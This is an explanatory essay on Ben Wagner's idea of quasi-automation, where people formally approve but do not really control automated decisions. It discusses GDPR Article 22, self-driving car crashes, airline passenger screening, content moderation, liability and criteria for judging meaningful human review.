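# Quasi-automation: Ben Wagner on human oversight without real control

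## What quasi-automation means

Quasi-automation is decision-making in which a person formally makes each decision but in practice only approves what a machine has already produced. The term comes from Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019), an article in the journal *Policy & Internet* about the legal and human rights problems of this kind of decision-making.

Wagner was then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, where he directed the Privacy and Sustainable Computing Lab. In an earlier study of algorithms and human rights for the Council of Europe, he had argued that important elements of decision-making, including discretion, "cannot be automated". Many people writing about technology and rights had recommended keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act or approve before an automated system's output takes effect. In the 2019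 article, Wagner argues that this protects human rights only when the person can really decide. Otherwise, he thinks it may make matters worse, because it obscures who is at fault and leaves the system that actually decides unchanged.

### Dividing work between people and machines

Wagner starts from function allocation, the old engineering problem of deciding which tasks in a system should go to people and which to machines. The classic treatment is a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which includes a list of eleven statements comparing the two. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints and defends the list. Fitts and his nine co-authors judged that people were better than the machines of their day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising,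 storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and calculating, and doing many things at once.

Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the operator. Fitts's team was more careful, writing that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future. When the Committee on Aviation Psychology presented the team's report, it recommended carrying out the research the report proposed.

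Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whose objections de Winter and Dodou set out, reject comparing the strengths of people and computers because they think those strengths aren't fixed. They argue that introducing a machine changes the human's job, often in ways nobody planned for. This happens in quasi-automation when a clerk who used to make decisions now confirms a computer's.

Wagner is interested in the entry on judgement and in the later advice to leave judgement with the operator. In his 1991 guidelines for aircraft automation, Charles Billings treated automation as one of several resources for a human who remains responsible for the whole system. Wagner also draws on Thomas Sheridan's recommendation, made in 2000, that the operator should stay in the "decision and control loop". He finds much the same advice in recent proposals on human rights and internet infrastructure. Few of them discuss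 human agency, but those that do require it.

The advice covers who should do a task but not whether they can do it. An engineer can assign judgement to a person and then design a job in which nobody could exercise it. Confirming a machine's outputs all day is also repetitive, routine work, which Fitts's list assigns to machines.

Policymakers still took up the advice. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined three EU policy documents on AI and argued that they did not reflect earlier research on the shortcomings of human control. She calls the focus on human control "insufficient and misguided". Wagner is less critical and wants to keep the human but change the conditions of the job.

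### The word "solely" in European law

Much of the concept's legal interest comes from the word "solely" in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Under any of the exceptions, the organisation may base the decision on specially protected kinds of personal data only in narrow circumstances.

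Human involvement therefore matters at two points under Article 22. If a person is involved before the decision, the article does not apply, because the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing. After an automated decision, human intervention is part of the remedy. If the person only rubber-stamps the computer's output, the organisation escapes the article's limits, and an applicant who asks for a human gets someone who can only repeat the computer's answer.

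The Article 29 Working Party, an independent European advisory body on data protection, recognised the first danger early. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". For example, if an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decisions remain solely automated. Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". That person should also consider all the available input and output data.

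In February 2018 the Article 29 Working Party revised the text to require the reviewer to consider "all the relevant data". Organisations also had to record in their data protection impact assessment how far a human takes part in the decision, and at what stage. The GDPR requires this study of risks for high-risk processing.

Wagner quotes the 2017 version of the guidelines, which already described token oversight, and he does not claim to have discovered the problem. He writes that the rules for purely automated decisions do not apply when people rubber-stamp the results. The Working Party reads the rules as applying, because it considers a rubber-stamped decision to be solely automated. This disagreement matters less in practice, because the Working Party could advise but not legislate, and an organisation with a named employee at the end of every process can plausibly report that a human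 decided. Somebody has to look inside the process to show otherwise. Within data protection law, the problem is therefore more one of proof and enforcement than of how the rules are written. The guidelines are of little use outside data protection law, where one of Wagner's three cases, the driver of a partly self-driving car, largely falls.

### Wagner's definition

Wagner defines quasi-automation as the use of people as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in a decision-making system that is completely automated in every other respect. The system would produce the same decisions without the person. The person formally makes the decision, and nothing may happen until they approve it, but they lack agency, a real ability to reach their own judgement in a case and change the outcome.

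Suppose a bank scores loan applications by computer. The software recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer must confirm each recommendation before the bank writes to the applicant. She has fifteen seconds per application, or 1,800 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. Her screen shows the score and the recommendation, but not the payslips and bank statements behind them. If she disagrees, she has to write a justification and wait for a manager while the next cases pile up. So she confirms the software's recommendation to refuse a loan, and the bank sends the refusal letter under her name.

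The Article 29 Working Party had used two loan examples to explain when Article 22 applies. In the first, a human decides whether to lend, based on a computer-generated profile. In the second, an algorithm decides, and the applicant receives the result without any meaningful human input. The hypothetical bank appears to follow the first example, but its algorithm effectively makes the decision, as in the second.

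If the officer instead has twenty minutes, the full file and the power to lend against the recommendation, the arrangement is no longer quasi-automated, even though the software and the signature at the end are the same. Quasi-automation describes the job that an organisation builds around the software, so inspecting the software alone would not distinguish the two versions.

The definition does not depend on how accurate the system is or why the organisation included a person. The officer would still be a rubber stamp even if the bank's scores were better than anything she could manage with the whole file in front of her. The bank may have put her there in good faith as a safeguard, then raised her workload until she could no longer act as one. Wagner suspects that some organisations include people partly to have someone who can take the liability, but that is a separate claim and needs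 its own evidence.

It is less clear how little agency a person must have for a process to count as quasi-automated. Taken strictly, the definition covers only systems that are completely automated except for a person who can do nothing but rubber-stamp the result. Later in the article, Wagner extends the term to people who "barely" have the time or the qualifications to make an informed decision, and most of his seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation are matters of degree. An officer with two minutes and half the file falls somewhere in between, and the definition alone does not settle whether her work counts. The term "quasi-automated" could also suggest a process that is half automated, whereas Wagner means one that is in substance automated, with a human involved only in form.

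### Neighbouring ideas

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect even an officer who has the complete file and all afternoon to read it. Quasi-automation comes from how the work is set up. The officer with fifteen seconds may distrust every score she sees and still have no means of acting on her doubts. Training might make her less credulous, but it would not solve this problem because she would still have too little time.

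Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", from a 2019 paper on human-robot interaction, describes the nearest human operator taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The idea clearly overlaps with the title of Wagner's article, but it applies only when something fails, whereas the loan officer is a rubber stamp even when every decision is sound.

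In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human is in the loop from whether a human appears to be, which gives four combinations. They call the case where a human seems to be involved but a machine has full control "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older technology, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. Their examples include chatbots that pass for people and a motor vehicle office clerk who must turn away a driver with a digital insurance card and has no authority to make exceptions. The clerk's role closely resembles the rubber-stamping Wagner describes.

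Wagner's test still differs from that of Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, who are troubled by a mismatch between appearance and reality. If the bank told every applicant that its officers never depart from the score, that mismatch would disappear, but the arrangement would remain quasi-automated because the officer would still formally hold the decision. They also use "in the loop" differently. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply it only to a person with meaningful discretion in particular cases, which excludes someone who just rubber-stamps decisions. Wagner objects to the phrase because he thinks it includes such a person.

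"Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts in Geneva. It is a standard that people who use such weapons should meet. Quasi-automation is one way of falling short of a comparable standard in civilian life. Wagner leaves the military setting aside, but he cites Roff and Moyes when he argues that an organisation should benefit legally from having a human present only if that person has a meaningful decision to make.

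The reverse of quasi-automation is human labour sold as artificial intelligence, where customers believe a machine is doing work that a person does. Wagner mentions companies that pretended an advanced AI system was transcribing voicemail when a call centre was doing it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this "faux automation". They describe the expenses app Expensify, which paid contract workers to read the receipts its software supposedly scanned, and delivery robots in Berkeley that workers in Colombia steered by sending new directions every five to ten seconds.

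Quasi-automation and faux automation are opposites, but they can be hard to tell apart in a real workplace. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues treat social media moderation as faux automation, because machines in 2019 often could not determine which rule applied to a post and people had to interpret it. Wagner counts Facebook's moderators among his cases of quasi-automation, because they had only seconds for each item and algorithms chose what they reviewed. Which description fits better depends on how often a moderator's own reading of a post changed what happened to it.

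## Three cases and the argument about liability

A rubber stamp may harm nobody and break no law. Wagner's objection to quasi-automation concerns its effect on legal responsibility, and his argument has four steps:

1. Some people who formally make or supervise automated decisions lack the time, training or information to decide anything.
2. The law counts their presence as human decision-making, so the special rules for automated decisions fall away.
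3. When something goes wrong, liability lands on these people, while the automated system escapes legal scrutiny.
4. Lawmakers should therefore apply the rules for full automation to quasi-automation as well, and people with little agency should carry little liability.

Wagner uses three cases as evidence: drivers of partly self-driving cars, police officers who search air passengers, and moderators who review posts for Facebook. He took no measurements of his own and relied on other people's studies, on journalism and, for the police, partly on conversations with people he does not name. The cases support different parts of the argument, and only the case of the drivers comes close to supporting all of it.

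### Drivers who have to take over

In 2019 the law typically still required a human driver in a self-driving car. According to the studies Wagner cites, a driver needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds and more than 800 metres in 30. Ordinary drivers are also not trained to take over. They find the car's mistakes hard to predict, because software tends to misidentify objects, whereas people tend to lose concentration. Wagner concludes that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable after an accident.

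The longer figure comes from a 2014 driving-simulator study of people resuming control of a highly automated car, so it does not describe drivers who are already watching the road, as makers of partly automated cars tell them to do. Wagner's better point is that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention. The driver is also an unusual example of a rubber stamp, because the car turns and brakes without anyone's prior approval. The driver has to notice a mistake and interrupt it.

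A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how liability can be assigned in practice. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving.

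The 5.6-second gap is well short of Wagner's 10 seconds. But the investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

Only the operator, Vasquez, was prosecuted, although the investigators had criticised both her and Uber. Uber reached a compensation settlement with Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and in 2019 Arizona prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

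Britain has since passed a law close to what Wagner proposed. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour. If the car signals the user to take over, the immunity lasts for a transition period and then ends. The handover studies are directly useful for deciding how long a person needs. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. However, the Act does little for the drivers Wagner had in mind, because anyone whose car still needs constant supervision remains its driver in law.

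### Police officers and airline bookings

The second case concerns passenger name records (PNR), the data airlines hold about a booking, such as the route, payment method and luggage. As Wagner describes it, software combines these records with other information, including social media data bought from private companies, and estimates how likely a passenger is to belong to a group of criminals. An officer then decides whether to search the passenger. In theory officers can ignore the software, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do. Police forces use the searches to check whether the system is targeting the right people, so they want a search result for every recommendation, whether or not the officer finds anything. He concludes that the algorithm in effect orders the search and the officer becomes liable for it.

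Two parts of this evidence are weak. Wagner cites a publication by Frontex, the EU border agency, which says that guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The figure covers travellers in general, and he infers that guards would have little more time for someone the software has picked out. His claims that officers follow every lead and are personally liable for mistakes rest largely on the unattributed conversations. He also reports that some officers can change the system, for example by adding "ticket paid in cash" as a variable and counting how many smugglers they catch, but he argues that this control comes after the fact and does not help an officer facing a particular passenger.

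The larger difficulty is that EU law puts another person between the software and the border. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive, requires each member state to have a passenger information unit, which receives the records and runs the automated checks. Staff must individually review every match "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Wagner does not discuss this review, although member states had been required to put the directive into national law by May 2018.

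The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanied its review of the directive, contains figures for both stages:

| Year | Passengers the software flagged | Passengers the units passed on | Share of matches that survived review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | about 1 in 6 |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | about 1 in 5 |

Out of every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged about 5,900, and staff discarded about 4,800 of those matches. The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers change or reject, was therefore roughly 81 per cent. Staff were clearly not approving whatever the software produced. They also had more than 12 seconds for review, since airlines send the records 24 to 48 hours before departure.

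The Commission supports the PNR system and presents the small number of passengers passed on as proof that it is well targeted. The same figures mean that most of the software's matches were wrong or not worth pursuing. The Commission also warns that member states did not compile their statistics in a standard way. A high override rate does not prove careful review, because some false matches arise when a passenger shares a name with somebody on a watch list, and a reviewer can often dismiss those without much thought. Other matches come from criteria such as a last-minute cash booking on a route that drug traffickers use, and for these the reviewer has to judge whether the suspicion itself is reasonable. The Commission's percentages do not separate the two kinds.

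The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, made this review central to the system's legality. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, had challenged Belgium's PNR law. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Because the system produces many false positives, the Court held that its suitability "depends essentially on the proper functioning of the verification" by staff. Units must give staff objective criteria for deciding whether a match really points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminated. The Court also barred self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention or review. It limited the databases that units may consult to those on people or objects that the authorities are seeking or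 have under alert, which appears to rule out the purchased social media data in Wagner's account.

Irion explains in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* (2022) that a unit may pass on only those matches that still raise a reasonable suspicion after the review. A reviewer who finds nothing suspicious must therefore stop the process, and so has real power to change the outcome. Police who are considering action against a passenger must also give the human review priority over the automated result, according to *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), a University of Groningen analysis of the judgment.

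Critics doubt that the review can do so much. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, could not tell from the judgment what the objective criteria were supposed to be. He had earlier worked for a German organisation bringing a similar case against the directive. He also doubts that any criteria could make up for the high rate of false positives, which he considers close to mathematically certain. Suppose that 100 passengers in a million are serious criminals and that the software classifies 99 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent correctly. It will flag 99 criminals and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one match in a hundred will be right. This explains why the software produces so many bad matches. A reviewer with more information could still reject them, but somebody would have to look into the travel of thousands of innocent people.

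The Groningen analysis objects that the Court overlooked automation bias and the pressure of reviewing so many matches. It cites reports that 99.7 per cent of matches in Germany were false and that only 0.1 per cent in Austria were correct. Those rates are far worse than the EU-wide ones, though the lack of standard statistics makes them hard to compare. Reviewers who discard most matches are unlikely to be deferring to the software in most cases. They may still defer too readily in the harder cases, which make up a larger share of the matches they pass on than of all the matches they review.

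Nearly three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, was still urging legislatures to amend their PNR laws. Its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) repeats that units must hold back matches that raise no reasonable suspicion after review.

There is good evidence of human agency in the passenger information units, at least over whether to discard a match. There is little evidence either way about the officer at the border. Wagner's contacts told him that officers feel bound to search everyone whose name arrives. That may well be true, but the officer would then usually be following a colleague's judgement. Searches also didn't help to calibrate the system everywhere. The Commission found that units in some member states complained that the authorities gave them little feedback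 on the matches they had passed on.

The claim about personal liability also needs narrowing. In Germany, for example, the constitution generally makes the state liable when an official breaches a duty towards a member of the public, and the state can recover what it pays from the official only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. An officer may face discipline or prosecution for an unlawful search, but Wagner does not identify any officer who was held personally liable for an algorithm's mistake.

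### Facebook's moderators

The Facebook moderators have the least time of anyone in the three cases. Wagner describes outsourced workers who have a few seconds for each item, including people in the Philippines who handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour. Software decides which complaints reach them, using factors such as the number of users who complained, how urgent Facebook considers the matter and whether the press is reporting on it. Other software then checks their answers for consistency. Wagner cites anecdotal reports that, outside urgent categories such as self-harm, dozens of users had to complain before anyone at Facebook looked at an item.

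A rushed decision can still change the outcome. If a moderator decides that a flagged photograph breaks the rules, it comes down. Wagner accepts that moderators may be doing work that nobody could yet automate, which fits poorly with his definition of quasi-automation as an otherwise completely automated system. He suggests that Facebook also employs them to give the impression that people are in control. Earlier in the article, he writes that platforms hide their human moderators to look like neutral technical services. A company could do both for different audiences, but Wagner does not reconcile the two claims.

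The case does not support the claim that the person in the loop is held liable. Wagner mentions no moderator who was legally liable for a bad decision, and a user whose post is removed has a dispute with Facebook rather than with the moderator. The moderators suffered from the work itself. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who said it had damaged their mental health.

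### Binary liability and the example of aviation

Wagner blames these problems partly on "binary liability", his term for the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault, never both. He connects it to a social need to find someone to blame. Once there is a human to blame, nobody examines the automated system, and it keeps making the same mistakes. He wants the law to consider both the human and the machine, and remedies to change the procedures that caused the harm as well as compensate the victim. Courts cannot order software to pay damages, so in practice "the machine" has to mean the company that built it or the organisation that uses it.

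Juries already divide fault in this way. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver, George McGee, reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The jurors set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

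Shared fault was an ordinary part of American and European tort law long before Wagner wrote, so binary liability poorly describes how courts award damages, though it describes other parts of the law better. Whether the rules on automated decisions apply is usually a yes-or-no question. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Tempe prosecutors likewise chose between charging one person and charging nobody. The Benavides verdict came six years after the crash, and few people who are refused a loan or stopped at an airport would bring such a lawsuit.

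As an alternative, Wagner points to aviation's "just culture", which Regulation (EU) 376/2014 defines. Pilots, controllers and other front-line staff are not punished for actions or mistakes in keeping with their experience and training, but "gross negligence, willful violations, and destructive acts are not tolerated". Because this standard takes training into account, an employer in Wagner's cases that gave its staff a few hours' instruction could not blame them for failing to act like experts.

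The regulation covers the reporting of safety incidents, though, and states that reporting is meant to prevent accidents, not to attribute blame or liability. It aims to make staff willing to admit mistakes so that others can learn from them. Other rules determine who compensates an injured passenger, mainly the Montreal Convention of 1999, which makes the airline liable for injuries without proof of fault up to a set amount. Wagner also cites aviation court decisions that concentrate on the organisation's liability. Together, these rules do resemble what he wants, because they protect the employee and make the company pay. If lawmakers borrowed only the just culture rule, they would protect the loan officer who rubber-stamps a refusal but do nothing for the applicant.

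### Whose liability?

Adding a human to a process also exempts it from legal rules less reliably than Wagner suggests. The 2017 guidelines had already said that a decision with only token human review still falls under Article 22, so the remaining problem is proving that a review was a formality. On this point, his argument supports better enforcement at least as much as new law. Article 22 does not govern police use of PNR data, because the EU has separate data protection rules for law enforcement, and the PNR Directive itself requires human review.

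A deeper problem is that Wagner uses "liability" in two senses. Sometimes he means what the operator may have to pay or suffer after a mistake, as with drivers and police officers. At other times he means the organisation's freedom from rules that would apply if no human were involved. He acknowledges the difference near the end of the article, writing that the argument "may not directly be linked to the personal liability" of the people in the loop, but that exemptions still bring organisations a real benefit.

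A car company can point to the driver both to satisfy a legal requirement and to deflect blame after a crash. These uses need different remedies. Britain's user-in-charge rule protects the driver from prosecution, while treating a rubber-stamped decision as automated removes the organisation's exemption from the rules on automated decisions. The case for ending the exemption is stronger, because it does not depend on showing that anyone has scapegoated the operator. A regulator could apply the rules to a bank whose loan officers only confirm scores, even if no loan officer had ever faced a claim.

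## Seven criteria for telling real review from a rubber stamp

A regulator that wants to treat rubber-stamped decisions as automated first has to recognise them. Wagner proposes seven criteria for this, in the following order:

| Criterion | What it measures | What points to quasi-automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time | How long the person has for the task | Little time |
| 2. Qualification | How well the person's skills and training fit the task | Weak qualifications |
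| 3. Liability | How much legal liability the person bears if something fails | Heavy liability |
| 4. Support | Psychological and other help to do the work sustainably | Little support |
| 5. Adaptation | Whether the system serves the person or the person has to adapt to the system | The person does most of the adapting |
| 6. Access to information | Whether the person can see everything relevant to the decision | Missing information |
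| 7. Agency | Whether the person has the authority to change the decision and regularly uses it | No authority, or very rare disagreement |

The authority test in the last row comes from the Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines. Wagner added that the person should use the authority "on a regular basis".

### No weights and no thresholds

Wagner does not rank the criteria or say how much of anything is enough. He words the first five as matters of degree and the last two as things the person must or should have. He doesn't say what to conclude when some are met and others are not. Counting how many are met would not work. A loan officer with an hour for each application, a finance degree, a supportive employer and the complete file meets most of the list, but she is still a rubber stamp if she can't change the result. A complete lack of time, skill, information or authority is enough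 on its own to make a review meaningless.

A fixed minimum time would not work either, because tasks differ. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a person needs less time to confirm that a picture shows somebody driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. Extreme cases are easy to identify without a general threshold. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, imagines someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. Cases in the middle range are harder, and employers would need an answer there. Wagner hopes they will give staff more time and training to avoid having their systems classified as quasi-automated, but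 a bank can't aim for a standard if nobody can tell it whether two minutes per application is enough.

Most of the criteria describe what a person needs in order to judge well, but liability is a clue to why the organisation put the person there. Wagner reasons that the more blame the operator will bear, the more likely it is that taking the blame is the operator's real job. This clue is unreliable, because a surgeon bears heavy liability and has a great deal of control over the operation, while Facebook's rushed moderators apparently bore no legal liability. Wagner also writes later in the article that people with greater agency should accept greater liability, so a reviewer in the kind of job he recommends would look worse on this criterion. It makes more sense to treat liability as a warning sign when it is out of proportion to control, as with a driver who has to take over a car within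 seconds.

Support and adaptation are weaker evidence. Counselling may keep a moderator well enough to stay in the job, but it doesn't give her more time for each post. And people have to adapt in some way to almost all office software. A narrower test would be more useful, which is whether the system makes it harder to disagree than to agree. It does if the loan officer has to write a justification only when she departs from the score.

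A small field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the list is incomplete. The researchers followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. The tutors read anonymised conversations and gave feedback on at least five a week. They had the expertise to teach the course, had a fair amount of freedom in how they did the oversight work, and found it mostly tolerable. But they disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference.

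The researchers then adapted the system to the tutors. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a way to share examples with other tutors gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether they were having any effect, and their feedback was in fact used to update the assistant only once. The study is too small to establish a general rule, since it covered eight tutors on one course, and little was at stake in any single conversation. Still, a reviewer who never learns what her interventions did can't get better at them, and none of Wagner's criteria covers this.

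### Testing the agency criterion

The last criterion looks the easiest to measure, because an organisation can count how often its reviewers disagree with the machine. An invented example shows the problem with relying on that count. A reviewer sees 1,000 yes-or-no cases in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 28.8 seconds for each, and the system gets 20 of them wrong. A perfect reviewer manages to find every mistake in that time, a second reviewer overturns 20 cases at random, and a third approves everything.

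| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review | Known errors caught, out of 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2% | 0 | 50 |
| Random | 2% | about 39 | about 1 |
| Rubber stamp | 0% | 20 | 0 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, but the random reviewer nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions. On average, the random overrides correct fewer than one of the system's 20 mistakes and turn more than 19 right answers into wrong ones. The rubber stamp does less harm because it adds no new mistakes. An employer who told staff to disagree more often to satisfy Wagner's criterion could therefore make the decisions worse.

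A low rate is just as hard to interpret. If the system erred once in 10,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer would disagree with it only about once every ten shifts, and Wagner would consider her agency doubtful. The EDPS reports that an external audit found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Whether a 5 per cent override rate is too low depends on how often VioGén was wrong and whether the officers changed the right cases.

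The last column of the table shows a better test. If the organisation secretly adds 50 cases it knows are wrong, the perfect reviewer catches all of them, the random one catches about 1 and the rubber stamp catches none. Airport security already does something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them.

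Planted errors have limits as well. Someone who rejected every case would catch all 50, so the test also has to count how many correct decisions the reviewer overturns. The errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will show only that she catches obvious mistakes. The test measures whether she notices a mistake, but not whether her manager lets the correction stand.

The biggest limit of testing reviewers with planted errors is that somebody must know the right answer. An X-ray image either contains a planted weapon or doesn't, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the correct outcome is unsettled for many human oversight tasks. In hiring, for example, the company that built the software and the employer using it may understand fairness differently. Planted errors would then test whether the reviewer shares the test designer's view of fairness. *Keeping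 an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is closer to what matters, but it also requires agreement on what counts as harm.

### When frequent disagreement is a bad sign

In May 2026 the EDPS published a list that EU institutions can use to assess their own arrangements, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It covers most of the same ground as Wagner's criteria but turns them into things an organisation can do or record:

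- **Time:** a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions.
- **Qualification:** training that includes known failures of the system, and periodic tests of how well staff decide without it.
- **Information:** a plain-language explanation of the system's reasoning and a score showing how confident it is.
- **Agency:** written authority to override the system, and the power to halt it entirely without fear of reprisal.

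The EDPS also wants organisations to measure staff's reaction times and how often they override the system and detect errors, and to plant anomalies regularly where this would harm no one. Reaction times show how much of the available time a reviewer uses, which Wagner's time criterion doesn't cover. If the reviewer in the invented example takes 3 of her 28.8 seconds, giving her a minute may change nothing.

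On liability, the EDPS asks organisations to look for the underlying cause of failures instead of blaming the operator. Like Wagner, it mostly avoids numerical thresholds, and it does not offer the list as a formal test of legal compliance.

Wagner and the EDPS differ on how often a reviewer should disagree with the system. Wagner wants reviewers to disagree regularly. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm has "deficiencies in its design", and organisations should not use it until they have dealt with the risks.

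Wagner and the EDPS can both be right about the same workplace, because Wagner is judging the reviewer, whereas the EDPS is judging the system. In 2019, staff in Europe's passenger information units discarded about four in five of the software's matches. Wagner would take that as good evidence that the staff had agency, and by the EDPS's reasoning it is also a reason to ask whether the software was fit for use.

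The conflict is more serious for a system that works well. If an organisation takes the EDPS's advice and uses only reliable software, its reviewers will find little to correct, and even the most careful will look like rubber stamps by Wagner's measure. The criterion would be more useful if "regularly" meant about as often as the system is wrong. Checking this requires estimating the system's error rate independently of the reviewers, for example by having someone else re-examine a sample of cases.

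### Reviewers with the wrong aims

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if four conditions hold:

1. **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
2. **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it.
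3. **Self-control:** the person can choose a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or extreme boredom may prevent.
4. **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

The first three match Wagner's list fairly well. Causal power is close to his agency criterion, epistemic access depends on time, qualifications and information, and support helps preserve self-control. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the three together make a person morally responsible. This gives a reason for Wagner's complaint about liability, because someone who lacks them is not morally responsible, whatever the law decides. Sterz and colleagues don't set thresholds either. They say that effectiveness is a matter of degree and that how much is enough depends on the context.

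None of Wagner's criteria is equivalent to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This person could have plenty of time, excellent qualifications and the complete file, and would regularly use their authority to disagree. They would satisfy Wagner's criteria and make the outcome worse. Less malicious motives can also distort an override rate. People in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed, or leave a mistake alone to avoid filing a report explaining the change.

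The racist admissions officer really is deciding, so Wagner's definition is right not to count the process as quasi-automated. But the case shows a limit of the criteria, since a real decision may be necessary to protect human rights, as Wagner argues, yet isn't sufficient.

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, shows how large the difference can be. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports on hiring and lending decisions by 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives more technical detail.

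The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would perform or repay well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

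Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of the 1,411 professionals, 477 had advice from the generic AI, 474 had advice from the fair AI, and 460 had no AI advice. Those with advice could see how the AI had graded each characteristic. The researchers warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

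The professionals did not rubber-stamp the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and the professionals using it discriminated against women and Italians.

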